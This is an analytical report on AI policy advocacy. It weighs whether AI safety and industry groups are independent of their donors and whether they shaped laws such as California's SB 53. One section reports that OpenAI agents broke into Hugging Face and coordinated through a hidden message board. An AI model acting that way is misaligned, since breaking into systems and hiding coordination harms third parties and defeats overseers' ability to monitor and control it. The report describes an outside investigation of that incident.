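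Trahan had accepted an override in June to win Republican support. That support matters less in the House since the election, but the bill still needs it in the Senate, and a bill without an override gives Obernolte and other Republicans little of what they originally wanted. Business groups would also lose their main reason to support federal duties, because without an override a company could face a new federal regulator and still have to follow stricter rules in California.

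The Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen and Demand Progress can support a federal floor without giving up any state law, so the November version is much closer to what they have asked for. But the methods that defeated the moratorium will not be enough to pass a federal floor. Hundreds of signatures helped show wavering Republicans that the moratorium was unpopular. To enact a floor, the groups will have to agree on details such as who oversees the auditors, keep that agreement through committee amendments in both chambers, and find Republican senators who will vote for the result. They will also need the signature of a president who ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

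## Judging whether a group is independent of its donors

Donors can tell a group what to say, but they seldom need to if they fund people who already agree with them. In *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, amuseonx writes that such a funder "never has to edit a sentence". The newsletter is hostile to AI safety groups, but its point applies to every donor in this field. The staff may believe everything they say, but donors still decide which beliefs have paid advocates in Washington. A reader therefore has to ask both whether a group could defy its donors and whether anyone would hear from it without them.

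### Five questions to ask

| Question | Where to look | What the answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group name its donors? | Its website and funders' grant lists | An open group can still depend entirely on one donor |
| How many donors does it have? | The same lists, traced back to the original fortune | Several donors may pass on the same money or share the same outlook |
| Would its proposals help or hurt them financially? | Donors' shareholdings and businesses | Some donors want influence or a cause's success more than profit |
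| Has it opposed them in public? | Statements, testimony and positions on bills | A group that keeps quiet to please a donor leaves no record of it |
| Could it survive losing the largest? | The largest donor's share of yearly revenue | Savings, and whether other funders would step in or leave too |

A group may have decent reasons for not naming its donors. Disclosure can deter people from supporting a cause, which is why in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state. But a group that asks Congress to trust its judgement on AI can reasonably expect questions about who funds it, even if the law lets it keep their names private.

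The question of whether a donor stands to gain financially is the easiest to misuse. DuckDuckGo and Proton, which have worked with the Tech Oversight Project, would gain from antitrust action against Google, but that action might still be justified. A donor's interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it isn't evidence of whether the argument is right.

Even a rough percentage helps answer the last question. Patriot Voices got 78% of its 2024 income from NetChoice and would hardly exist in its present form without that money. The Tech Oversight Project got perhaps 38% from Omidyar Network that year, so losing that funding would probably have meant layoffs but not closure. Public opposition to a donor is the strongest of the five kinds of evidence for independence because it can cost the group money, but it is also the rarest.

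### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that Americans distrust AI because effective altruist billionaires paid for a propaganda campaign. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks called the network behind the campaign the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a small group that includes Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

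Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better answer. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which these donors don't talk about. If their money had created the distrust, extinction should rank near the top of people's worries. China and the United States also differ in too many ways for a gap between their polls to show the effect of philanthropy.

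Weiss-Blatt's claim that funding is concentrated is better supported. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of these donors, and many groups that seem separate share a funder. But her map also includes university laboratories and blogs, and groups can use similar language without taking part in a plan.

Totals for the whole network can also mislead. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a conservative report from Bull Moose Project, puts Coefficient Giving's grants at $3.9 billion, a figure that appears to cover every cause, including malaria and farm animals. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

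### The White House and effective altruism

The administration took up the theme in September 2026, after several AI executives had called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. A memo by a Trump political adviser from outside the White House then circulated inside it. The memo, which Axios obtained, described effective altruism as a fringe movement and placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the movement's foundation. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it listed his sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband once led Open Philanthropy.

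Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists, but this is a weak reply because family and financial ties exist whatever label people accept. A stronger reply is that the worry extends well beyond the movement. Axios noted that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who all compete with Anthropic, had also called for slowing down. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. She described the attacks as a way to discredit that anxiety before it turns into legislation.

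Effective altruism is easy for a Republican White House to attack. About 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, and the memo dwells on shrimp, veganism and the rights of "digital minds". But many people who take money from effective altruist funders don't share the funders' views on shrimp, for example, so these details don't help a reader judge whether a particular group would defy its donors.

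### The charge that Anthropic's allies fund its watchdogs

A more specific accusation concerns donors' investments in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were early investors in the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) accused the company's allies of supporting seemingly independent organisations that warn about AI.

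Bass (2026) took the argument furthest in a long post on X. He claimed that Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio. Good Ventures money supports METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI. Bass concluded that both groups needed Anthropic not to fail, and that METR was in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

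The figures are Bass's own, and even if they are right, his conclusion goes too far. A foundation that owns shares in a company has a reason to want it to prosper, but the company doesn't control the foundation's grants and can't dismiss a grantee. It's also unclear whether frightening stories serve the foundation's financial interest. Bass thinks they advertise Anthropic's products, but they could equally lead to strict laws that reduce its profits.

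Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said the centre keeps strict editorial independence from its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. NBC disclosed the centre's funding from the Future of Life Institute in a story by a Tarbell fellow. These safeguards help protect stories from donor interference, but donors still decide whether the country has more reporters covering AI risk or more covering, say, hospital prices. Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology. Readers could test this by comparing fellows' stories with those of their colleagues in the same newsrooms.

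### One funder, many voices

Adam Kovacevich's complaint about an "echo chamber" concerns a different donor, Omidyar Network. He told Pluribus News that the tech industry's opponents are organised labour, industries that technology has disrupted, and foundation-funded public interest groups. He believes Omidyar increases the number of those public interest groups.

Its reply, that the technology industry can spend far more, is true but addresses fairness rather than independence, which was Kovacevich's concern. Besides making grants, Omidyar itself endorsed 17 AI-related bills in California in 2025. It later withdrew one endorsement, and nine became law. Anamitra Deb, its senior vice president, said that one immediate measure of success was "how many bills we can get signed". A legislator who hears from Omidyar and three of its grantees about the same bill has some reason to count them as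 fewer than four independent voices.

But Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told Pluribus News that Omidyar brings advocates together and then trusts them to lead. The groups' different workloads fit her account. In 2025 the Tech Oversight Project's California branch backed seven bills, a project of California Common Cause backed a dozen and Common Sense Media sponsored two. Kovacevich's list also weakens his case, because unions and publishers would have opposed the industry even without Omidyar's money. Legislators should apply the same discount to separate letters from members of Chamber of Progress, the self-described centre-left industry coalition that he runs.

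### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Critics on the left suspect that AI safety rules help the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can easily pay the fixed costs of compliance, and requiring a licence to train advanced models could keep new competitors out altogether. A leading developer can also ask for a law that requires what it already does, which earns it credit for responsibility while its rivals bear most of the cost. Opponents of regulation on the right make the same charge, and the super PACs that attack "doomers" say the rules would favour Anthropic.

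*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter from November 2026, accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Its signatories included critics of the technology industry such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor.

The state laws have revenue thresholds that put most of the duties on companies like Anthropic and very few on startups, so the charge is much stronger against licensing than against the disclosure laws that states have passed. It does identify a real limit to those laws, though. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it already followed most of the rules, so its support was poor evidence that the bill was demanding.

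Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. A company could do this and still seek regulation to hurt its competitors, if it wants rules at about the level it already meets and resists anything stricter. A group that takes money from such a company, or from its shareholders, is most convincing when it asks for stricter rules than the company will accept.

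### Shares in Anthropic and grants to its critics

In 2024 Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. Omidyar's chief executive at the time, Mike Kubzansky, told Pluribus News that Anthropic had a reputation for "transparency, accountability, and safety". Omidyar and Ford also fund groups that lobby on AI.

Omidyar's Anthropic shares create a conflict of interest, because some of the bills supported by the groups it has funded affect the shares' value. Omidyar and Anthropic both endorsed SB 53. But the Tech Oversight Project and Public Citizen, which have both received Omidyar money, want states to be free to go further than any federal law. That would probably cost Anthropic more than the FRONTIER Act would, so funding these groups is a poor way for Omidyar to protect its investment.

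The size of the stake also matters, because a holding that is a tiny part of a foundation's assets is unlikely to change its grants. Pluribus News did not give the price or say how the three foundations divided the shares, but the stake has probably grown in value if they kept it. Grantees could address most of the problem by disclosing the foundations' shares whenever they lobby on a bill that affects Anthropic.

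### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to The Next Web. They reported that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board.

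Redwood had received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the safety research infrastructure that Redwood belongs to "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". So Redwood would struggle to replace Coefficient, its largest known donor.

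That dependence looks awkward mainly because of Coefficient's ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Moskovitz, who supplies most of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Those ties could lead people to suspect that Coefficient's grantee will be hard on OpenAI. Berger answered that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less at stake in the two companies' quarrel than others do. Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the history is less one-sided than the Anthropic ties suggest.

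The main concern here, however, is OpenAI's influence over the investigation, not Redwood's donors. OpenAI chose the investigators and let them into the building. A company in that position can limit what outsiders see, and investigators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. None of the five questions about donors would reveal this. Readers would learn more from knowing whether OpenAI could delay or edit the report, which records it withheld, and whether Redwood could have published its findings over the company's objection.

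### Common Sense Media's alliance with OpenAI

Common Sense Media campaigned for limits on children's use of AI chatbots and then joined OpenAI on a California ballot measure. Omidyar Network provides some of its funding, and its founder, James Steyer, has said that this support helped it reach more policymakers and families. A reader would learn little about the alliance with OpenAI by searching the group's donors, because a company can influence a group as its campaign partner without giving it a grant.

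Working with a company on a measure can be sensible. OpenAI has the money to fight an initiative it dislikes, and a group that wins its support may get a rule passed that would otherwise fail. But the group risks accepting weaker terms and letting the company advertise a trusted children's charity as its ally.

A reader can judge which happened by comparing the duties, exemptions and penalties in the joint measure with those in the chatbot bill that Common Sense Media sponsored in 2025 and Governor Newsom vetoed. The group's later positions matter too. By signing the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, it showed that it was still willing to ask for rules that its former partner might not like.

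### The Center for AI Safety against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It said that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" because it warned about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety added that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its promises to pause on its own, and that it was presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.

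The centre has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter. Tallinn's fund supports its lobbying arm. Two early investors in Anthropic have therefore funded an organisation that tried to damage the company's reputation just before its flotation. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the theory that Anthropic's shareholders control the AI safety movement through their grants.

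The statement doesn't prove that the centre is independent of all its donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn may agree with the criticism or not mind it, and neither runs Anthropic. Past grants are also hard to take back, so the centre may have risked little if it no longer needed the money. The statement didn't visibly hurt the flotation either, which raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

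An attack on one developer can also help its rivals. The signatories include Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another company, River AI. The accelerationist Guillaume Verdon and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also signed, and the members of this seemingly broad coalition had different reasons for wanting Anthropic to look bad. A check of the centre's independence should cover ties to Anthropic's rivals as carefully as ties to Anthropic.

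The Center for AI Safety was not fully open at first about its part in the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it announced that it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort. The statement's website gives contact addresses at the centre, so its role wasn't secret, but someone who read only the press release would have taken it for one signatory among many.

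The Dossier makes a more serious complaint of this kind. It reports that two people who worked at the centre incorporated Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, without publicising their jobs there. If that is true, Humans First deserves the same scepticism as Patriot Voices.

### An industry-funded case

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) publicised a Wired investigation which found that the group had paid for influencer advertising on TikTok and Instagram through outside vendors. The vendors approached "left-of-center" influencers followed by women interested in lifestyle and family, and the advertisements didn't disclose who had paid for them.

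Build American AI does badly on the five questions. Leading the Future helps fund it, and it almost certainly has other donors it doesn't name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Light regulation would directly benefit its known backers. It has no record of publicly opposing them, and because it is part of their network, it probably couldn't survive losing them.

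The Tech Oversight Project's account has its own slant. It called the Leading the Future network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", but the known donations to the network include personal gifts from OpenAI's president and a Palantir co-founder. Such gifts are a good clue to what a company's leaders want, but the company's other shareholders do not pay for them.

Transformer, which covers AI politics and is published by the Tarbell Center, also has funders with an interest in the subject. It investigated a nonprofit that sent most of its money to the consultancy that had created it. The resulting article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, quotes Nathan Leamer of Build American AI replying that Transformer's own backers were on "an ideological crusade". Transformer publishes a full list of its donors, so readers can check his complaint. It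 has also criticised the AI safety side, including Public First Action, for disclosing less than Leading the Future does, which it would have had little reason to do if it only served its donors.

The consultancy story shows another gap in the five questions. People who control a nonprofit may profit from it as contractors without giving it anything. Form 990 lists the highest-paid contractors, and a reader should compare the owners of those contractors with the group's founders and board.

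### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to ask its critics who funded them. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who objected to its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Several nonprofits also opposed the plan, and Encode filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

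In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is hostile to OpenAI, reproduces its nine requests. Several concerned Musk, but one sought the name of every person or organisation that had funded Encode, with amounts and dates. Another sought all documents and communications about SB 53, which was still before the California legislature. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand although he had taken no part in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

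OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas were routine and that Encode had joined the case without fully disclosing its funding. He said lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate.

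Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of SB 53. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he said that Encode had never taken money from Musk and had refused to hand over any documents. OpenAI did not respond to the refusal. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

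The requests produced very little. Kwon later said the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered, and nothing he published showed that Musk had funded Encode. In another case, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the head of a critical group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, had named the company after the street. In January 2026, a federal judge ordered a jury trial in Musk's lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

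Even an unsuccessful subpoena was a burden for the nonprofits. Encode had only three full-time employees, and Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the publicity. The request about SB 53 covered every communication about the bill, whoever had sent it, so it is hard to defend as a search for Musk's money.

O'Leary's question about competitors was fair, though, and part of the answer is in public records. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund Encode, according to his fund's grant list. OpenAI was right that someone with a stake in a competitor had given money to a critic, but it had suspected a different billionaire. Encode could have weakened OpenAI's case by publishing its funders and the amounts they gave before anyone asked. It has since published a list of names.

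### When the watchdogs' money comes from AI shares

Conflicts like Tallinn's will become more common. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026) estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI accounted for roughly $220 billion of that. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

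If the owners gave away 10% of these assets each year, they would distribute $37 billion, several times the Gates Foundation's yearly spending. Most of it would pay for causes other than AI, but even 2% of that $37 billion would be $740 million, far more than the campaigning groups now receive.

Both numbers could be badly wrong. Berger thinks the assets may be nearer $400 billion but considers the estimate highly uncertain because it depends on the value of two companies. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy Americans have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, the same $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion. Reich also expects wealth advisers to steer new donors towards donor-advised funds, where money can stay for years. Berger replied that these funds pay out about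 20% a year on average, although Reich noted that some accounts pay out almost nothing.

The money would also rise and fall with the companies' share prices. If the shares lost half their value before the owners sold them, the funding would drop from $37 billion a year to $18.5 billion. The Next Web warns that the budget for auditing AI would then shrink just as the need for audits grew. That would be true if a serious accident caused the drop, but if investors had simply decided that AI was less powerful than they thought, the need for scrutiny might fall too.

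A long boom in AI companies could be harder on a safety group's independence than a crash. A group whose donors hold Anthropic or OpenAI stock becomes richer as those companies grow, and its staff know, without anyone threatening them, that a law that slowed the companies down could reduce next year's grants. The donors may sincerely want strict rules, but they would pay for them through both their grants and the fall in their shares.

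Donors can loosen this connection by selling shares before they give, or by paying several years of a grant upfront. A group can save part of its income in good years and seek donors whose money comes from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving still relies mainly on a Facebook fortune, which gives it some protection if Bass is wrong about how much of that fortune is now in Anthropic. Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for scrutiny only until governments are ready to regulate. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have funded a federal office to do this work. Congress could have cut that funding, but it would not have depended on the price of AI shares.

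## Judging whether a group changed the law

A group's influence on a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. If a bill would have passed anyway, in the same year with the same wording, its supporters had no influence. A group can also have influence without winning, for instance by getting a legislature to pass a bill that the governor then vetoes.

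Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so readers have to judge its influence from indirect evidence, which varies widely in quality.

### Four kinds of evidence

Wording that a statute shares with a group's earlier draft is the strongest evidence that the group influenced the law, because two people rarely write the same long sentence by chance. Researchers can search for such matches by computer. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compared state documents on AI in schools with one another and with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. It counted identical runs of five, eight and ten words, and found text from the template in guidance from West Virginia and Utah. The counts alone don't show who copied whom, so a reader also needs to know the documents' dates and check whether both borrowed from an older source.

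When a bill and a group's paper share language, an older source for both is often easy to miss. Omidyar Network (2026) wrote a letter supporting AB 1776, a California antitrust bill, and described the bill as the product of three years' study by the state's Law Revision Commission. If a foundation's policy paper used the same language as AB 1776, the commission would be the most likely source of both.

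Legislators' accounts are the next best evidence, since legislators know who took part in the negotiations and which objections changed their minds. They also have reasons to flatter allies and play down a company's role, so a press release thanking ten groups is weak evidence. An account is more useful if it ties a particular change to particular people or embarrasses the person giving it. A California committee gave this more useful kind of evidence of the industry's influence when it wrote that SB 53's September amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns.

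Timing is weaker evidence of influence. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 to meet executives from Google, Nvidia and other companies. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act. But four days is too short to draft a 269-page bill, and Obernolte had been seeking a Democratic partner for months. The draft also required outside audits, whereas Shaw reported that the institute's parent association and its members wanted voluntary safety standards. The trip may have affected how the aides handled the bill later, but its date is no evidence that the companies shaped the text. Timing is stronger evidence when a legislator changes position just after a group acts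 and nothing else has happened in between.

Claims of credit are the weakest evidence because groups need victories to show their donors. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Omidyar Network gave "enormous credit" to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and praised seven organisations by name, along with "many other" unnamed ones. Readers can't tell from this statement which of them influenced the law.

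### Rival explanations

Even when there is good evidence that a group was involved, a law may have passed for other reasons. Voters may have wanted it already, a large company may have dropped its opposition, an accident may have alarmed legislators, or the bill's author may have held the same views for years. Wiener, for example, needed no persuading in 2025 that California should regulate frontier AI, since he had carried SB 1047 the year before.

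These explanations don't always exclude a group's influence, because the group may have helped bring about the other cause. If SB 53's sponsors persuaded Anthropic to support the bill, the sponsors deserve some credit for whatever that support achieved. They deserve much less if Anthropic had already decided to back a bill of this kind.

Organised labour is a strong alternative explanation for California's rules on AI at work. In autumn 2026 Newsom signed limits on how employers may use AI to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, treated these limits as a response to union demands. Omidyar Network had endorsed bills on hiring and workplace surveillance a year earlier. But unions have members, campaign money and long relationships with Democratic legislators, so the laws could easily have passed without the foundation's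 support.

Governor Gavin Newsom also had his own reasons to sign AI bills. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) noted that he was widely expected to run for president and wanted attention on his AI guardrails. He held a public event to sign 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI. A group that had backed all 13 could report that every one was signed, even if it hadn't changed his mind about any of them.

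### Omidyar Network's seventeen bills

Groups often present the number of successful bills they backed as a measure of their influence. Omidyar Network's 2025 count is a good one to check because the group published its whole list before the results were known. On 18 August, Omidyar Network (2025) endorsed 17 California bills. It later withdrew one endorsement, and Governor Newsom signed nine of the remaining 16, or 56%.

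A group's success rate can look high compared with the share of all bills that become law, but low compared with the share of bills the governor signs. Micheli's *California Bills* (2025) reports that legislators introduced 2,397 bills that year and 794 became law, or 33%. Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025) reports that 917 bills reached Newsom and he vetoed 123, a signing rate of 86.6%.

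Neither the 33% nor the 86.6% is a fair comparison. The 33% includes hundreds of bills that had already failed when Omidyar Network chose its list, as well as placeholders, which legislators introduce to reserve a bill number before they have worked out the contents. Micheli (2025), in *Some Statistics from the 2025 Legislative Session*, counted 390 "spot" bills and 481 "intent" bills, though some may be in both categories and legislators later turn some into real proposals. The 86.6%, by contrast, leaves out every bill that died before reaching the governor, which may include several of Omidyar Network's 16.

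A fairer comparison uses only bills that had passed their first chamber, which a bill normally had to do by mid-August. Micheli counted 936 such bills in the Assembly and 600 in the Senate. If 794 of those 1,536 became law, the rate was 52%. At that rate, 16 bills chosen at random would have produced 8.3 laws on average, compared with Omidyar Network's nine.

The 52% benchmark is still too low because some of the 1,536 bills had failed in the second chamber by 18 August. But many of the other bills were uncontroversial, while powerful companies were fighting several of the AI bills, so getting nine signed may have been harder than it looks. These two errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

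Even with a perfect benchmark, an evaluator could easily miss a real effect. Suppose each of the 16 bills had a 50% chance of becoming law without Omidyar Network and a 60% chance with it. The endorsements would have added 1.6 laws on average, a worthwhile effect for a press release and some letters. But chance alone commonly shifts the number of laws from 16 such bills by about two in either direction. A count of nine is therefore compatible with no influence, a useful amount, or even a little harm.

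The withdrawn endorsement was almost certainly for SB 243, a companion chatbot bill that was on the August list and became law but is missing from the nine that Omidyar Network (2025) celebrated in October. If so, ten of the original 17 bills passed. A group that abandons a bill because legislators have weakened it may be behaving well, but its success count then omits a law if the bill passes.

An endorsement may also involve very little work. The legislative database in CalMatters' *Omidyar Network* records the network's position on four of the 17 bills and one appearance at a hearing, for SB 53. Newsom signed nine of the bills, including two of those four. The database may be incomplete, and the network may have argued for other bills in private, but there is no sign here that bills were more likely to be signed when the network did more work on them.

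### The other groups' counts

Pluribus News reported results for three organisations that Omidyar Network funds. The table's last column gives the number of laws to expect if each bill had the same 52% chance of becoming law.

| Group | Bills backed | Signed | Success rate | Expected at 52% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Omidyar Network, without the withdrawn endorsement | 16 | 9 | 56% | 8.3 |
| Tech Oversight Project's California branch | 7 | 6 | 86% | 3.6 |
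| California Common Cause's technology initiative | 12 | 4 | 33% | 6.2 |
| Common Sense Media, as sponsor | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.0 |

The Tech Oversight Project has the best record, with six successes out of seven bills (86%). If its bills were chosen at random and each had a 52% chance, it would do at least this well about 7% of the time. But groups don't choose bills at random. If it endorsed bills late, when they were already close to passing, the governor's ordinary signing rate would produce almost exactly the same result. Telling skill from careful selection would require knowing when it endorsed each bill.

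California Common Cause's initiative matched the 33% rate for all bills introduced. A group that backs difficult bills early will lose more often and may still change the law more than one that joins winning campaigns at the end, so this rate doesn't make the initiative the least influential of the four. Some of its losses may also be temporary, because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session and legislators held several technology bills over to 2026 (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). Common Sense Media's two bills are too few to support any conclusion.

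The four totals add up to 20 signatures but represent far fewer separate laws. The social media warning law that Common Sense Media sponsored is also one of Omidyar Network's nine, and other bills probably appear on several lists. A funder that added up its grantees' victories would count some laws more than once.

### SB 53: moderate evidence for the sponsors

SB 53's three official sponsors had more opportunity to shape the bill than its other supporters did. The bill already included whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster before the governor's experts published their final report, so those provisions more likely came from Wiener and the sponsors. Most of the disclosure rules were added after the report and more likely came from the experts.

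It is unclear how much of this Wiener would have done alone. California would probably have passed some transparency law without these three groups, though perhaps later and with fewer provisions, because Wiener was willing to author it, the governor had promised to act, and companies had already accepted similar commitments. The evidence that the sponsors made a difference is moderate. It would be strong if a dated draft from one of them matched the statute's wording.

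The case that the other supporters changed the law is weak. The Tech Oversight Project's California branch was one name in a long list. Omidyar Network's representative testified on 11 September, after the last major amendments and one day before the bill won an Assembly vote by 38 votes. Her testimony is unlikely to have changed the text or the result.

The evidence of influence is stronger for opponents than for any supporter because the committee explained the September cuts, but its explanation doesn't show who obtained which cut.

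### The 99 to 1 vote: moderate evidence for the opponents together

The vote margin doesn't show how much outside groups influenced the result, because the moratorium's defeat was settled before the vote. Their influence depends on whether some version of the moratorium would have survived if they had stayed silent.

Children's advocates might have helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn dropped her compromise with Ted Cruz a day after making it, once advocates had attacked a specific phrase in it. That timing is relatively good evidence of their influence. But she had local reasons to oppose the ban and had already promised to remove it, and other Republican senators had their own doubts.

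There is moderate evidence that the opponents as a whole kept a moratorium out of the law, and somewhat weaker evidence that children's advocates were decisive at the end. The evidence that the large joint letters affected the outcome is weak, because no senator whose vote mattered is known to have cited them as the reason for that vote.

### A vetoed chatbot bill: influence on legislators, but no law

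Common Sense Media sponsored a bill in 2025 to restrict AI chatbots for children. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. According to the trade association CCIA, he wrote in his veto message that the bill was too broad and that SB 243 would already create a framework for chatbot developers.

Getting a contested bill through two chambers is moderate evidence that the sponsor influenced legislators, although child safety is popular and many would have supported the idea anyway. The sponsor did not change the law in 2025, unless its stricter bill made SB 243 look like a reasonable compromise and helped it pass. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

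The defeated campaign's later effects are hard to judge. In 2026 Newsom signed 13 bills on children, social media and AI. The campaign may have helped bring these laws about, but by then Common Sense Media had allied itself with OpenAI on a ballot measure, and the governor had his own reasons to act. The best way to find out how much of the vetoed text survived would be to compare it with the new laws clause by clause.

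Claims that opponents influenced the veto need the same caution. CCIA praised SB 243 for avoiding "an overbroad ban on AI products", and Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing the other bill. He may have taken the argument from the industry or already held the same view. The White House's part in stopping Utah's HB 286 is much better documented, because it sent a written objection before the bill stalled and the Speaker of the House mentioned the administration's concerns.

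### What research on lobbying has found

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the dramatic ones. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this by choosing 98 federal issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on, then following them from 1999 to 2002. They grouped participants into sides by the outcome they wanted, whether or not they worked together. A presentation by Baumgartner (2008) lists 214 sides and 2,221 important advocates, 40% of whom were government officials.

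About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same issues to see whether the winners are still winning. One reason resources explained so little, according to the paper, is that most sides contained both rich and poor organisations. The coalition for SB 53 was similarly mixed, with Anthropic and a small student-founded group on the same side.

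Support from officials predicted success much better than money did. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, reported that the side with more high-level officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions from political action committees won 50%. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials choose to lead on issues where they see a strong side and expect to win. Some officials were therefore joining campaigns that would have succeeded anyway, so recruiting an official would raise a campaign's chances by less than the full difference.

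The original study also found a strong bias towards the status quo. This bias helped the groups that opposed a federal override in 2025, and it will hinder them if they now try to pass a federal floor. When policy did change, the change tended to be large, which gives groups a reason to keep working on a bill that has failed several times.

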